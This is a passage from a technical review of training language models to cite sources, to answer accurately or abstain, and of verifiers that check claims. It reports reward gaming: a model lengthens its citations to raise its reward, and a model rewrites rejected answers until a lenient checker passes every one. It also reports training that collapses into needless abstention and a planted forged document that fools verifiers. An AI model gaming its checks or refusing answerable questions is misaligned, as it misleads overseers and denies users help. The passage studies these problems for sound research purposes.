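Suppose the model gives the sentence about $41.2 million a probability of 0.40 with page 12 alone and 0.01 with only the rest of the filing. The reward for citing page 12 is log(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. If the model cites page 3 instead, and the sentence has a probability of 0.01 with page 3 alone and 0.50 with only the rest of the filing, the reward is log(0.01/0.50), or about −3.9.

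Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a model fine-tuned to cite sentences in long documents. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used preference training on 2,000 questions to make the model favour answers with these citations over the originals. With GPT-4o as the judge, average citation F1 on five sets of questions rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Repeating the sampling and selection with the trained model raised it to 79.1.

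The correctness of the answers hardly changed, from 69.6 to 69.8, as expected, because the reward scores the citations for each statement and not the statement itself. The reward also measures how much the cited text raises the model's probability of writing the statement, not whether the text implies it. This undervalues citations of repeated information. If a filing gives the revenue on page 12 and again on page 40, deleting page 12 barely lowers the probability of the sentence, so a good citation of page 12 receives almost no reward.

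#### A shortcut through longer citations

The citations with the highest rewards tended to be slightly longer than the originals. When Chuang and colleagues trained on them without correcting for this, the model learned to produce longer citations rather than better ones. The average citation across the five sets of questions grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9, and F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5, below the score before training.

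To remove the shortcut, the researchers padded the shorter citations in the training pairs with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished the better answer. F1 then rose to 71.5. But when they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 with the same reward, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell to 64.4, losing nearly all of the gain.

### Results from 2026

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2-Cite* that a marker such as "[2]" is little more than a placeholder to a model, only weakly linked to the second document. Their system, C²-Cite, is trained by imitation. It replaces the marker's internal representation with the average representation of all the tokens in that document. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether a citation should come next. If so, the system picks the document whose average best matches the model's current state.

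Their main comparison is with FRONT, the system from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024). FRONT uses preference training, with cited answers from a GPT model as the better examples and answers from a weaker model as the worse ones.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, train a model to write an answer, label the errors in its own citations and then write a corrected version. The labels distinguish cited passages that don't support the sentence from those that are irrelevant to the question. To build the first training examples, one program checks support, another checks relevance, and GPT-4o writes the corrections. The researchers keep an example only if the correction improves both the citations and the answer. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct labels, versions that reach a set quality,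 and corrections at least as good as the first attempt. The paper's baseline is CaLF, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best-cited answers.

The table gives each baseline's score first and the new system's second. The two systems use different underlying models, so their scores are not comparable with each other.

| System and baseline | Questions | Citation F1 | Correctness of answers |
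|---|---|---|---|
| C²-Cite, compared with FRONT | average of three sets | 50.3 → 53.2 | 20.7 → 24.3 |
| FineRef, compared with CaLF | ASQA | 81.5 → 84.9 | 41.7 → 43.1 |
| FineRef, compared with CaLF | ELI5 | 73.1 → 76.3 | 18.4 → 21.4 |

C²-Cite and FRONT were trained on different examples, so the first row does not isolate the effect of the new markers. A better comparison is a model trained on the same examples as C²-Cite but with ordinary markers, which reached an F1 of only 32.8 and a correctness of 22.1. The design of the markers therefore seems to matter a good deal.

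Training a model to cite can also make its answers worse. On QAMPARI, where each answer is a list, the untrained model scored 18.6 for correctness with a simple prompt, while models trained with FRONT and C²-Cite scored 9.5 and 13.8. Yu and colleagues found that a model's answers were less correct after training on examples with citations than after training on the same examples without them. They suspect that citation markers disrupt the writing patterns the model learned earlier.

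FineRef's advantage over CaLF is modest, given that CaLF's F1 had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on ASQA and 4.2 on ELI5 across three runs. But the correction step clearly helps, raising citation F1 on ASQA from 77.4 in the first attempt to 84.7 and correctness from 38.6 to 43.1. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Peng and colleagues used different models to judge support in training and testing, so errors peculiar to the training model are less likely to inflate the results. FineRef's rewards compare answers with reference answers and passages with sentences, but do not measure whether the reference answers or passages are true.

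#### Recovering the paper that an author cited

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a sentence from a scientific paper, hide its citation and have a model search an index of papers for the missing source. The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise, so computing it does not require judging whether a paper supports the sentence. The model can select only papers that its searches have returned, so it cannot invent a reference.

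After reinforcement learning on 350 passages, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, found the author's source for 59.8% of 299 test passages, up from 49.4%. Without this training, GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7% and Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0%. Most of Qwen3-4B's improvement came from better searching. The right paper appeared in its search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%. When the paper appeared, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up only from 84.2%.

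The reward treats the author's choice as the only right answer, although several papers may support the same sentence and the author may have chosen badly. In *CiteGuard* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, a search system using GPT-4o matched the author's citation in 45.1% of cases, but 62.9% of its suggestions agreed with citations that human experts accepted. People attempting the same task found the author's paper only 69.2% of the time. A reward based on matching would therefore have given zero to many acceptable citations.

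#### Unfamiliar subjects

Some of the benefit carries over to subjects outside the training data. A model trained with FineRef only on ASQA had a citation F1 of 59.1 on ELI5, compared with 76.3 after training on ELI5 itself and 10.4 with no citation training. The loss was small when the datasets were swapped. Training only on ELI5 gave a score of 81.3 on ASQA, compared with 84.9 after training on ASQA.

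Training ATTRICITE on computer science papers raised its accuracy on biomedical papers from 42.9% to 54.1%, about the same gain as in computer science. Its accuracy was lower in biomedicine both before and after training, which suggests that the biomedical passages were harder rather than that the training failed to transfer.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A model may take an answer from its training data and then look for a passage that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalisation* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a supporting document, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

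Suppose the company changes the revenue figure on page 12 from $41.2 million to $38.7 million. A model that takes the figure from the page will now report $38.7 million, while one that relies on its memory may still write $41.2 million and cite page 12. Before the change, both models would have given the same answer and citation, so ALCE would have scored them equally.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, on real questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test had three steps:

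1. They recorded a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the biggest penguin.
2. They added the bare phrase to a different document.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated text does not make it evidence about which penguin is biggest. But in trials where the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

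These results show that a model can cite a document because of matching words, even when the document contains no real evidence. They do not show where the answer came from, since the model could have read it in a genuine passage and then cited the altered document as well. Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure is the share of planted documents that the model cited, which may differ greatly from the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use. They acknowledge that they tested one model and assumed that the added text does not change how it arrives at its answer.

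Most of the training methods above do not measure faithfulness. Menick and colleagues state that GopherCite's training does not try to ensure that a quotation reflects the reason for the answer. SelfCite comes closest, because its reward depends on what happens when the cited text is removed. But a passage can influence a statement without supporting it, and Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires both, so a high reward does not establish that a citation is faithful.

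### Why support becomes likelier but not certain

In these experiments, training made supported citations more frequent, often by a wide margin. Training can also make invented citation numbers rarer, although a mask or a fixed list of sources can rule them out altogether. The effect on the correctness of answers was mixed, and most of the experiments did not measure faithfulness.

In all of these cases, fine-tuning makes correct citations more likely. It does not add a step that checks each new sentence against the cited passage and blocks a mismatch, so even a high F1 score does not guarantee that a particular citation is correct.

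## Fine-tuning models to state facts accurately or abstain

Training a model to cite helps only when it has documents to cite. Many questions come without any, so the answer depends on what the model learned from a very large body of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Developers have tried to make such answers more accurate by fine-tuning, at first by having weaker models imitate stronger ones.

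### Imitation and style

In 2023, several groups announced that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations that users had shared. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

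Training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT clearly changed its style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of answers before training and 98% after. But factual accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

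| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22% | 27% |

Some of the fall in the second row may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty sentence containing the right name can count as wrong. But the table gives no evidence that broad imitation added knowledge. One imitator explained a family of learning algorithms as confidently as ChatGPT and in the same layout, but got everything wrong. Crowd workers without expertise can easily miss such errors.

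The last row shows that fine-tuning can improve factual accuracy when the examples resemble the task. That training set had only about 6,000 questions, none copied from the test, so it probably helped the models use what they had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues thought fine-tuning generally works this way, and warned that training a model to state facts it has not learned might teach it to guess.

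### Learning new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested that warning on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first established which facts the model could already produce. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers in all. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, and divided the known facts by whether the most probable answer was always, sometimes or never correct.

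They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on other questions. Because the models always answered, lower accuracy meant more false answers.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the models had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. As training continued and the models learned them too, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line:

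accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was greatest when a training set contained only one kind of fact. In each cell, the first figure is for training stopped at the peak, and the second is for training that ran for 50 passes.

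| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on facts the model had always got right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right before training | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on facts it didn't know, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half the questions it had previously always answered correctly. The table also shows that training on facts the model had sometimes got right worked better than training on facts it had always got right. The choice of examples therefore affects how well a model uses its knowledge, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style.

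The experiment covered one model and short answers. A study by Ren and colleagues from the same year used multiple-choice questions and shorter training. Gekhman and colleagues report that its results agree with theirs, and that Meta took such findings into account when choosing fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models.

Later researchers disagree more about the cause than about the effect. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. They pointed out that accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there (−3.0 instead of −8.3). *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares this explanation with two others and finds that interference is the main cause. New facts overwrite stored ones, and the more the two overlap in the model's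 internal representations, the more the model forgets.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is a habit of guessing, the developer has to train the model on examples of admitting ignorance. If the cause is interference, the developer has to protect the facts the model has already learned. The 2026 paper reports two ways to do this. Self-distillation keeps the model's output distribution close to what it was before, and it let the model learn new facts while keeping old ones. Freezing some of the parameters also preserves old facts but prevents the model from learning new ones.

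Both causes may be at work. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which resembles interference. It also cites Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models' answers to unfamiliar questions mimic the responses to unknown questions in their training examples, which resembles a habit.

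Either way, adding the corrected revenue figure of $38.7 million to the document store avoids two problems with training it into the model, which would learn the figure slowly and might lose other facts.

#### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

If models copy how their training examples handle unknown facts, those examples can teach them to abstain. In the training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model still answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training did not lower it. Multiplying this accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

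| Training, stopped at the peak | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, but its share of right answers also fell by nearly 7 points, which the 61.8% figure alone does not show. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful wrong answers are.

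### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that even a model trained only on true text should produce some falsehoods. They compare writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take a set of plausible statements, made up of valid statements V and errors E. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, all of them valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if a program accepts the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

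rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of the accepted statements. The proof counts two kinds of mistake:

1. Suppose the program accepts a share f of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with a probability of at least f.
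2. Suppose the program rejects a share g of the valid text. If δ is small, the model also gives the rejected statements a total probability of about g. The valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Errors must make up the rest.

The model therefore generates errors at a rate of at least f + g, minus the two small terms. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test, which makes the error rate on the test (f + g)/2.

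The bound matters for facts such as birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern distinguishes a true date from a false one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of a sample made up of items seen only once estimates the probability that the next item will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved an earlier version of this bound that did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

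The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Fine-tuning doesn't tend to keep δ small, so it can in principle remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, but it is a poor model of ordinary text.

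### How grading rewards a guess

If fine-tuning could remove these errors, something else must explain why they persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know." Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but may still score such a response below a fair answer with invented details.

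They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to put the rule in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering is worthwhile if its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds.)

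| Probability that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in some national examinations. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them openly, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the prominent rankings reward guessing. Stating the confidence threshold for answering also makes comparisons between models fairer. A hidden penalty can favor models that answer often or models that abstain often, depending on its size, whereas a model given the threshold can adjust to it.

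#### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the emphasis on grading. It argues that language models hallucinate because their architecture leads them to fill gaps in their data with plausible text, and that incentives change only the form hallucination takes. It relies on evidence from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*. They report that false statements persisted there even without the incentives, and that only an external system for checking truth eliminated them.

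Kalai and colleagues also trace the errors to pretraining, but they disagree over whether a model can learn to withhold them. The relabelling experiment shows that it can to a large extent, since wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% without an external system. Many errors remained, however, and a better scoring rule does not by itself give the model a fact it lacks.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading favours guesses, but also points to overconfidence. Overconfidence is a serious problem for the penalty rule, which assumes that the model can estimate p. A model that is right 60% of the time when it estimates p at 0.90 will answer when the threshold is 0.75, and lose an average of 0.60 points per answer.

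The rule, like the citation rewards, depends on a correct answer key. If the graders take the key from the uncorrected filing, a confident answer of $41.2 million earns a full point.

### Rewards for accuracy and abstention

Developers can build the same incentives into training. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 with preference training, using a fact-checking program to pick the better answer in each pair. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes two systems from 2025 that use reinforcement learning. RLFH splits a response into single statements and turns a judgement of each into a reward, while FSPO rewards the factual accuracy of each reasoning step.

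In longer answers, a model can raise its score by leaving things out. Suppose one description of a company makes ten claims, eight true, and another makes two, both true. A reward for the share of true claims favours the second description, at 100% against 80%, though the first contains four times as many true claims. A reward for the number of true claims has the opposite fault, because it doesn't penalise the model for adding doubtful ones. A claimed gain in factual accuracy therefore means little without the length of the answers and the share of questions the model declined.

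For short answers, the simplest reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with this reward made models more accurate but eliminated abstention, leaving a high rate of false answers, as expected from the argument about grading. TruthRL, another system described in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gives separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and expressions of uncertainty. It reduced hallucination across several tasks.

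The reward for abstaining determines how cautious the model becomes. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining only when p > t, which is the same rule that the penalty of t/(1 − t) rewards. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

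#### Training that collapses into silence

A fixed reward for abstaining may not work as intended because training compares it with the rewards for other answers. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

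Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers with a reward of −1 and two abstentions with a reward of 0. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of 1.73. If the developer lowers the reward for abstaining to −0.9, the average becomes −0.975 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so the advantage is still 1.73. In groups with no right answer, the size of the reward for abstaining doesn't affect the advantage, as long as it is higher than the reward for a wrong answer. *KARL* finds that such groups dominate the training of abstention.

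The model may therefore learn to abstain on every question it finds hard, including those it could have learned to answer. Once all eight answers in a group are abstentions, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

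The proposed remedies make the reward depend on the question. *KARL* first trains the model to find out what it can answer, then adjusts how often it abstains. *TIAR* adapts to the difficulty of each question without a stated risk level. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search before answering, sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p\*, where p\* is an adjusted estimate of the model's chance of success. The average reward for answering is p\*, so answering is the better choice when p\* is above one half. The method also sets a minimum for the estimated chance of success, so that the model does not start abstaining on hard questions too early. If training begins to collapse, it lowers the reward for abstaining.

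### Frontier models without search

Current models still differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, reports three figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

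The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%, although only about one in eight of its answers is false. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so at most 4% of all its responses can be wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

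The table gives hallucination rates for several models. The October 2026 version of the test omits questions that had become too easy, so its rates are not comparable with those from the earlier version.

| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | earlier | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | earlier | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | earlier | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | earlier | 50% |
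| Claude Fable 5.2 | October 2026 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the clearest gain over its predecessor. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), its accuracy rose by 4 points while its hallucination rate fell by 41 points, so it did not reduce its errors just by answering less. By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points although its test score also rose, by 7. Both can rise together. For example, a model that goes from 50 right and 18 wrong answers per hundred questions to 60 right and 20 wrong raises its net score from 32 to 40 and its hallucination rate from 36% to 50%.

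Developers' own tests show the same trade-off. Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without documents. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, answered 60.1% of an internal set of hard questions correctly without search and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

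A published rate can also depend on undisclosed details. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed that figure to 2% and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Both of Astra's figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, so the two organisations evidently measured different things.

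## Checking claims with a verifier

A model trained to abstain still states some falsehoods, and a verifier can look for them after the model has finished its answer. (Developers also use verifiers earlier, to compute training rewards.) The process usually has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim has lost, so that "It rose by 4%" becomes "The company's wage costs rose by 4% in 2025".
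3. Find evidence for or against each claim.
4. Judge each claim against the evidence.
5. Delete, rewrite or flag the claims that fail.

An error at any step can let a false claim through or remove a true one, as these invented examples show.

| Step | Error that passes a false claim | Error that removes a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split | "Costs rose because wages rose" becomes "Costs rose" and "Wages rose". Both are true, and the "because" escapes the check. | "Analysts doubt that sales will double" becomes "Sales will double". |
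| Restore context | "It rose by 4%" refers to profit, but the program fills in wage costs, which did rise by 4%. | "It" refers to wage costs, but the program fills in profit. |
| Find evidence | The search finds an old filing and misses the correction. | The search misses the page that gives the figure. |
| Judge | The verifier accepts the 2024 figure for 2025. | The verifier rejects "$6.5 million" because the table gives 6,500, in thousands. |
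| Act | The rewritten sentence contains a new error. | The program deletes a whole sentence because one part is false. |

### Splitting, searching and rewriting

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to select the content that evidence could confirm or refute, restore its missing context, and note how its parts relate before splitting it. If the model cannot restore the context, it stops. The selection matters because answers also contain examples and hypothetical cases. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a program that treats these as factual claims may penalise the answer unfairly.

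Studies conflict on whether splitting a claim into parts improves the final verdict, according to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026). The paper suggests that splitting helps only when the program has evidence matched to each part and judges the parts reliably. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for whether a split preserves the truth of the original claim. The method in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the parts to find evidence but scores that evidence against the full claim. It still misses half-truths, where a passage supports the claim but information elsewhere defeats it.

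Giving a cautious judge less evidence mainly makes it accept fewer true claims. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge citations in scientific papers. It accepted 16% or 17% of the correct citations, depending on the prompt, when given only the abstracts of the cited papers, and 36% or 38% when given the full text. Every citation it accepted was correct.

Rewriting carries a different risk, because a model can keep changing a rejected answer until it passes. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues let a model revise answers up to ten times in response to a checker's objections. One checker, a language model with a published set of instructions, approved 38.7% of the original answers and 100% of the final ones, including all 14 answers to questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source text. A stricter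 checker, which Amazon sells, approved 10.5% of the original answers and 23.6% of the final ones, including only one of the 14.

### Checking against a document and against the world

Later verifiers follow the designs of three systems. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long answer into short "atomic" facts and reports the share that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) has a language model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, send queries to Google Search and judge the claim from the results. MiniCheck (Tang et al., 2024) is a small model trained to decide whether a supplied document supports a claim. Its 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing dataset and 21,000 written by a much larger model.

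MiniCheck tests whether a document supports a claim, so if it is given the stored filing, it should accept the false revenue figure of $41.2 million. SAFE comes closer to testing truth because its web search might find the correction. But it still relies on documents, and the old figure may well appear in more of the search results than the corrected one.

An attacker can exploit this dependence by planting a document. If a forged filing lists revenue of $52 million, it fully supports a claim of $52 million, and a verifier that accepts the claim is working as designed. Kekatos and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Du and colleagues showing that planted evidence can manipulate fact-verification systems. Amazon Web Services similarly warns in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that its own checker validates malicious or manipulated content as it stands.

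One defence is to take evidence from a source that outsiders cannot edit. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking financial answers that can compare figures with data filed at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. If a question sets a cut-off date, the tool also rejects sources published after it. These rules would stop the forged filing but not the revenue error, because the original filing is genuine and was published before the cut-off. Kekatos and colleagues propose that a checker should guarantee that it considered every relevant document in a declared set of sources up to a stated time. This would help with the revenue error if the set included the correction.

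### How accurate verifiers are

Researchers measure verifiers against human labels, which are often wrong or debatable. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gathered examples from 14 benchmarks that ask whether a document supports a statement. They first discarded about 42% of the examples because statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation" were ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own. Of the 1,749 examples in their final collection, 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

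Those counts are minimums because people inspected only 344 examples, where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three automated judges accepted. Nobody inspected a wrong label if all four models agreed with it. The inspectors initially agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the cases.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples considerably changed the macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements).

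| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine verifiers. Its main weakness was claims that require several steps of reasoning. Some of the general rise in scores may come from the method, since Seo and colleagues considered correcting a label only when a model disagreed with it. They excluded the four models that flagged the examples from this comparison, but other models may make similar judgements.

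Verifiers make many more errors on harder tests. *Peerify* (2026) tests them on claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, with four possible verdicts. No verifier scored above 0.38 on 300 claims that people labelled by hand. Always answering "partially supported", the correct verdict for 107 of the claims, would have scored 0.36. The benchmark's automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of the 300, so bad labels cannot explain most of the failures.

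Guan and colleagues tested verifiers on 357 answers that five models gave to multi-step financial questions. Of these, 190 were wrong. The judge in the table is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model.

| Method | Right answers accepted (of 167) | Wrong answers accepted (of 190) | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 167 | 190 | 53% |
| Language model as judge | 155 | 120 | 44% |
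| FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 23% |

FinVerify uses the same model to extract figures, periods and units, then applies fixed rules to them. It rejected 65 right answers and left another 33 undecided. The comparison favours FinVerify because it could read filing tables that the judge did not have, and because the researchers had derived its rules from the same 190 errors. Checking sums is not enough, since by the researchers' automated count 145 of those errors came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two from arithmetic or signs. One answer compared Walmart's figure for the 2025 financial year with Tesla's for 2024.

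### What a verifier does to the error rate

Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and that a verifier catches 80% of false claims but wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. It keeps 81 of the 90 true claims and 2 of the 10 false ones. The error rate falls from 10% to 2/83, or about 2.4%.

A reader usually wants a whole answer without errors. If errors are independent, an answer of 20 claims is fully correct with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, when the claims are unchecked, and (81/83)²⁰, or 61%, when they have all passed the verifier. In practice, errors often come in groups, for instance when several claims rest on one misread page. At the same error rate, grouping leaves more answers without any error, but the faulty ones contain several errors each.

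The verifier also removes 9 true claims along with 8 false ones. How good this bargain is depends on how many claims were false at the start. If c is the share of false claims that the verifier catches and r the share of true claims that it rejects, then

odds of falsehood after = odds before × (1 − c)/(1 − r)

The factor here is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so odds of 10 to 90 become 2 to 81. The table shows the results of the same verifier on three sets of 100 claims.

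| False claims at the start | Error rate afterwards | True claims removed | False claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 9 | 8 |
| 30 | 8.7% | 7 | 24 |

When the generator is accurate, most of the claims the verifier deletes are true, which is a reason to flag doubtful claims instead of deleting them. A developer can also change the score at which the verifier rejects a claim, and can use statistical methods to set it with a proven limit on errors.

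The invented verifier is better than both methods Guan and colleagues tested. If undecided answers count as removed, the factor in their data is 0.68 for the language-model judge and 0.27 for FinVerify.

### When generator and verifier share mistakes

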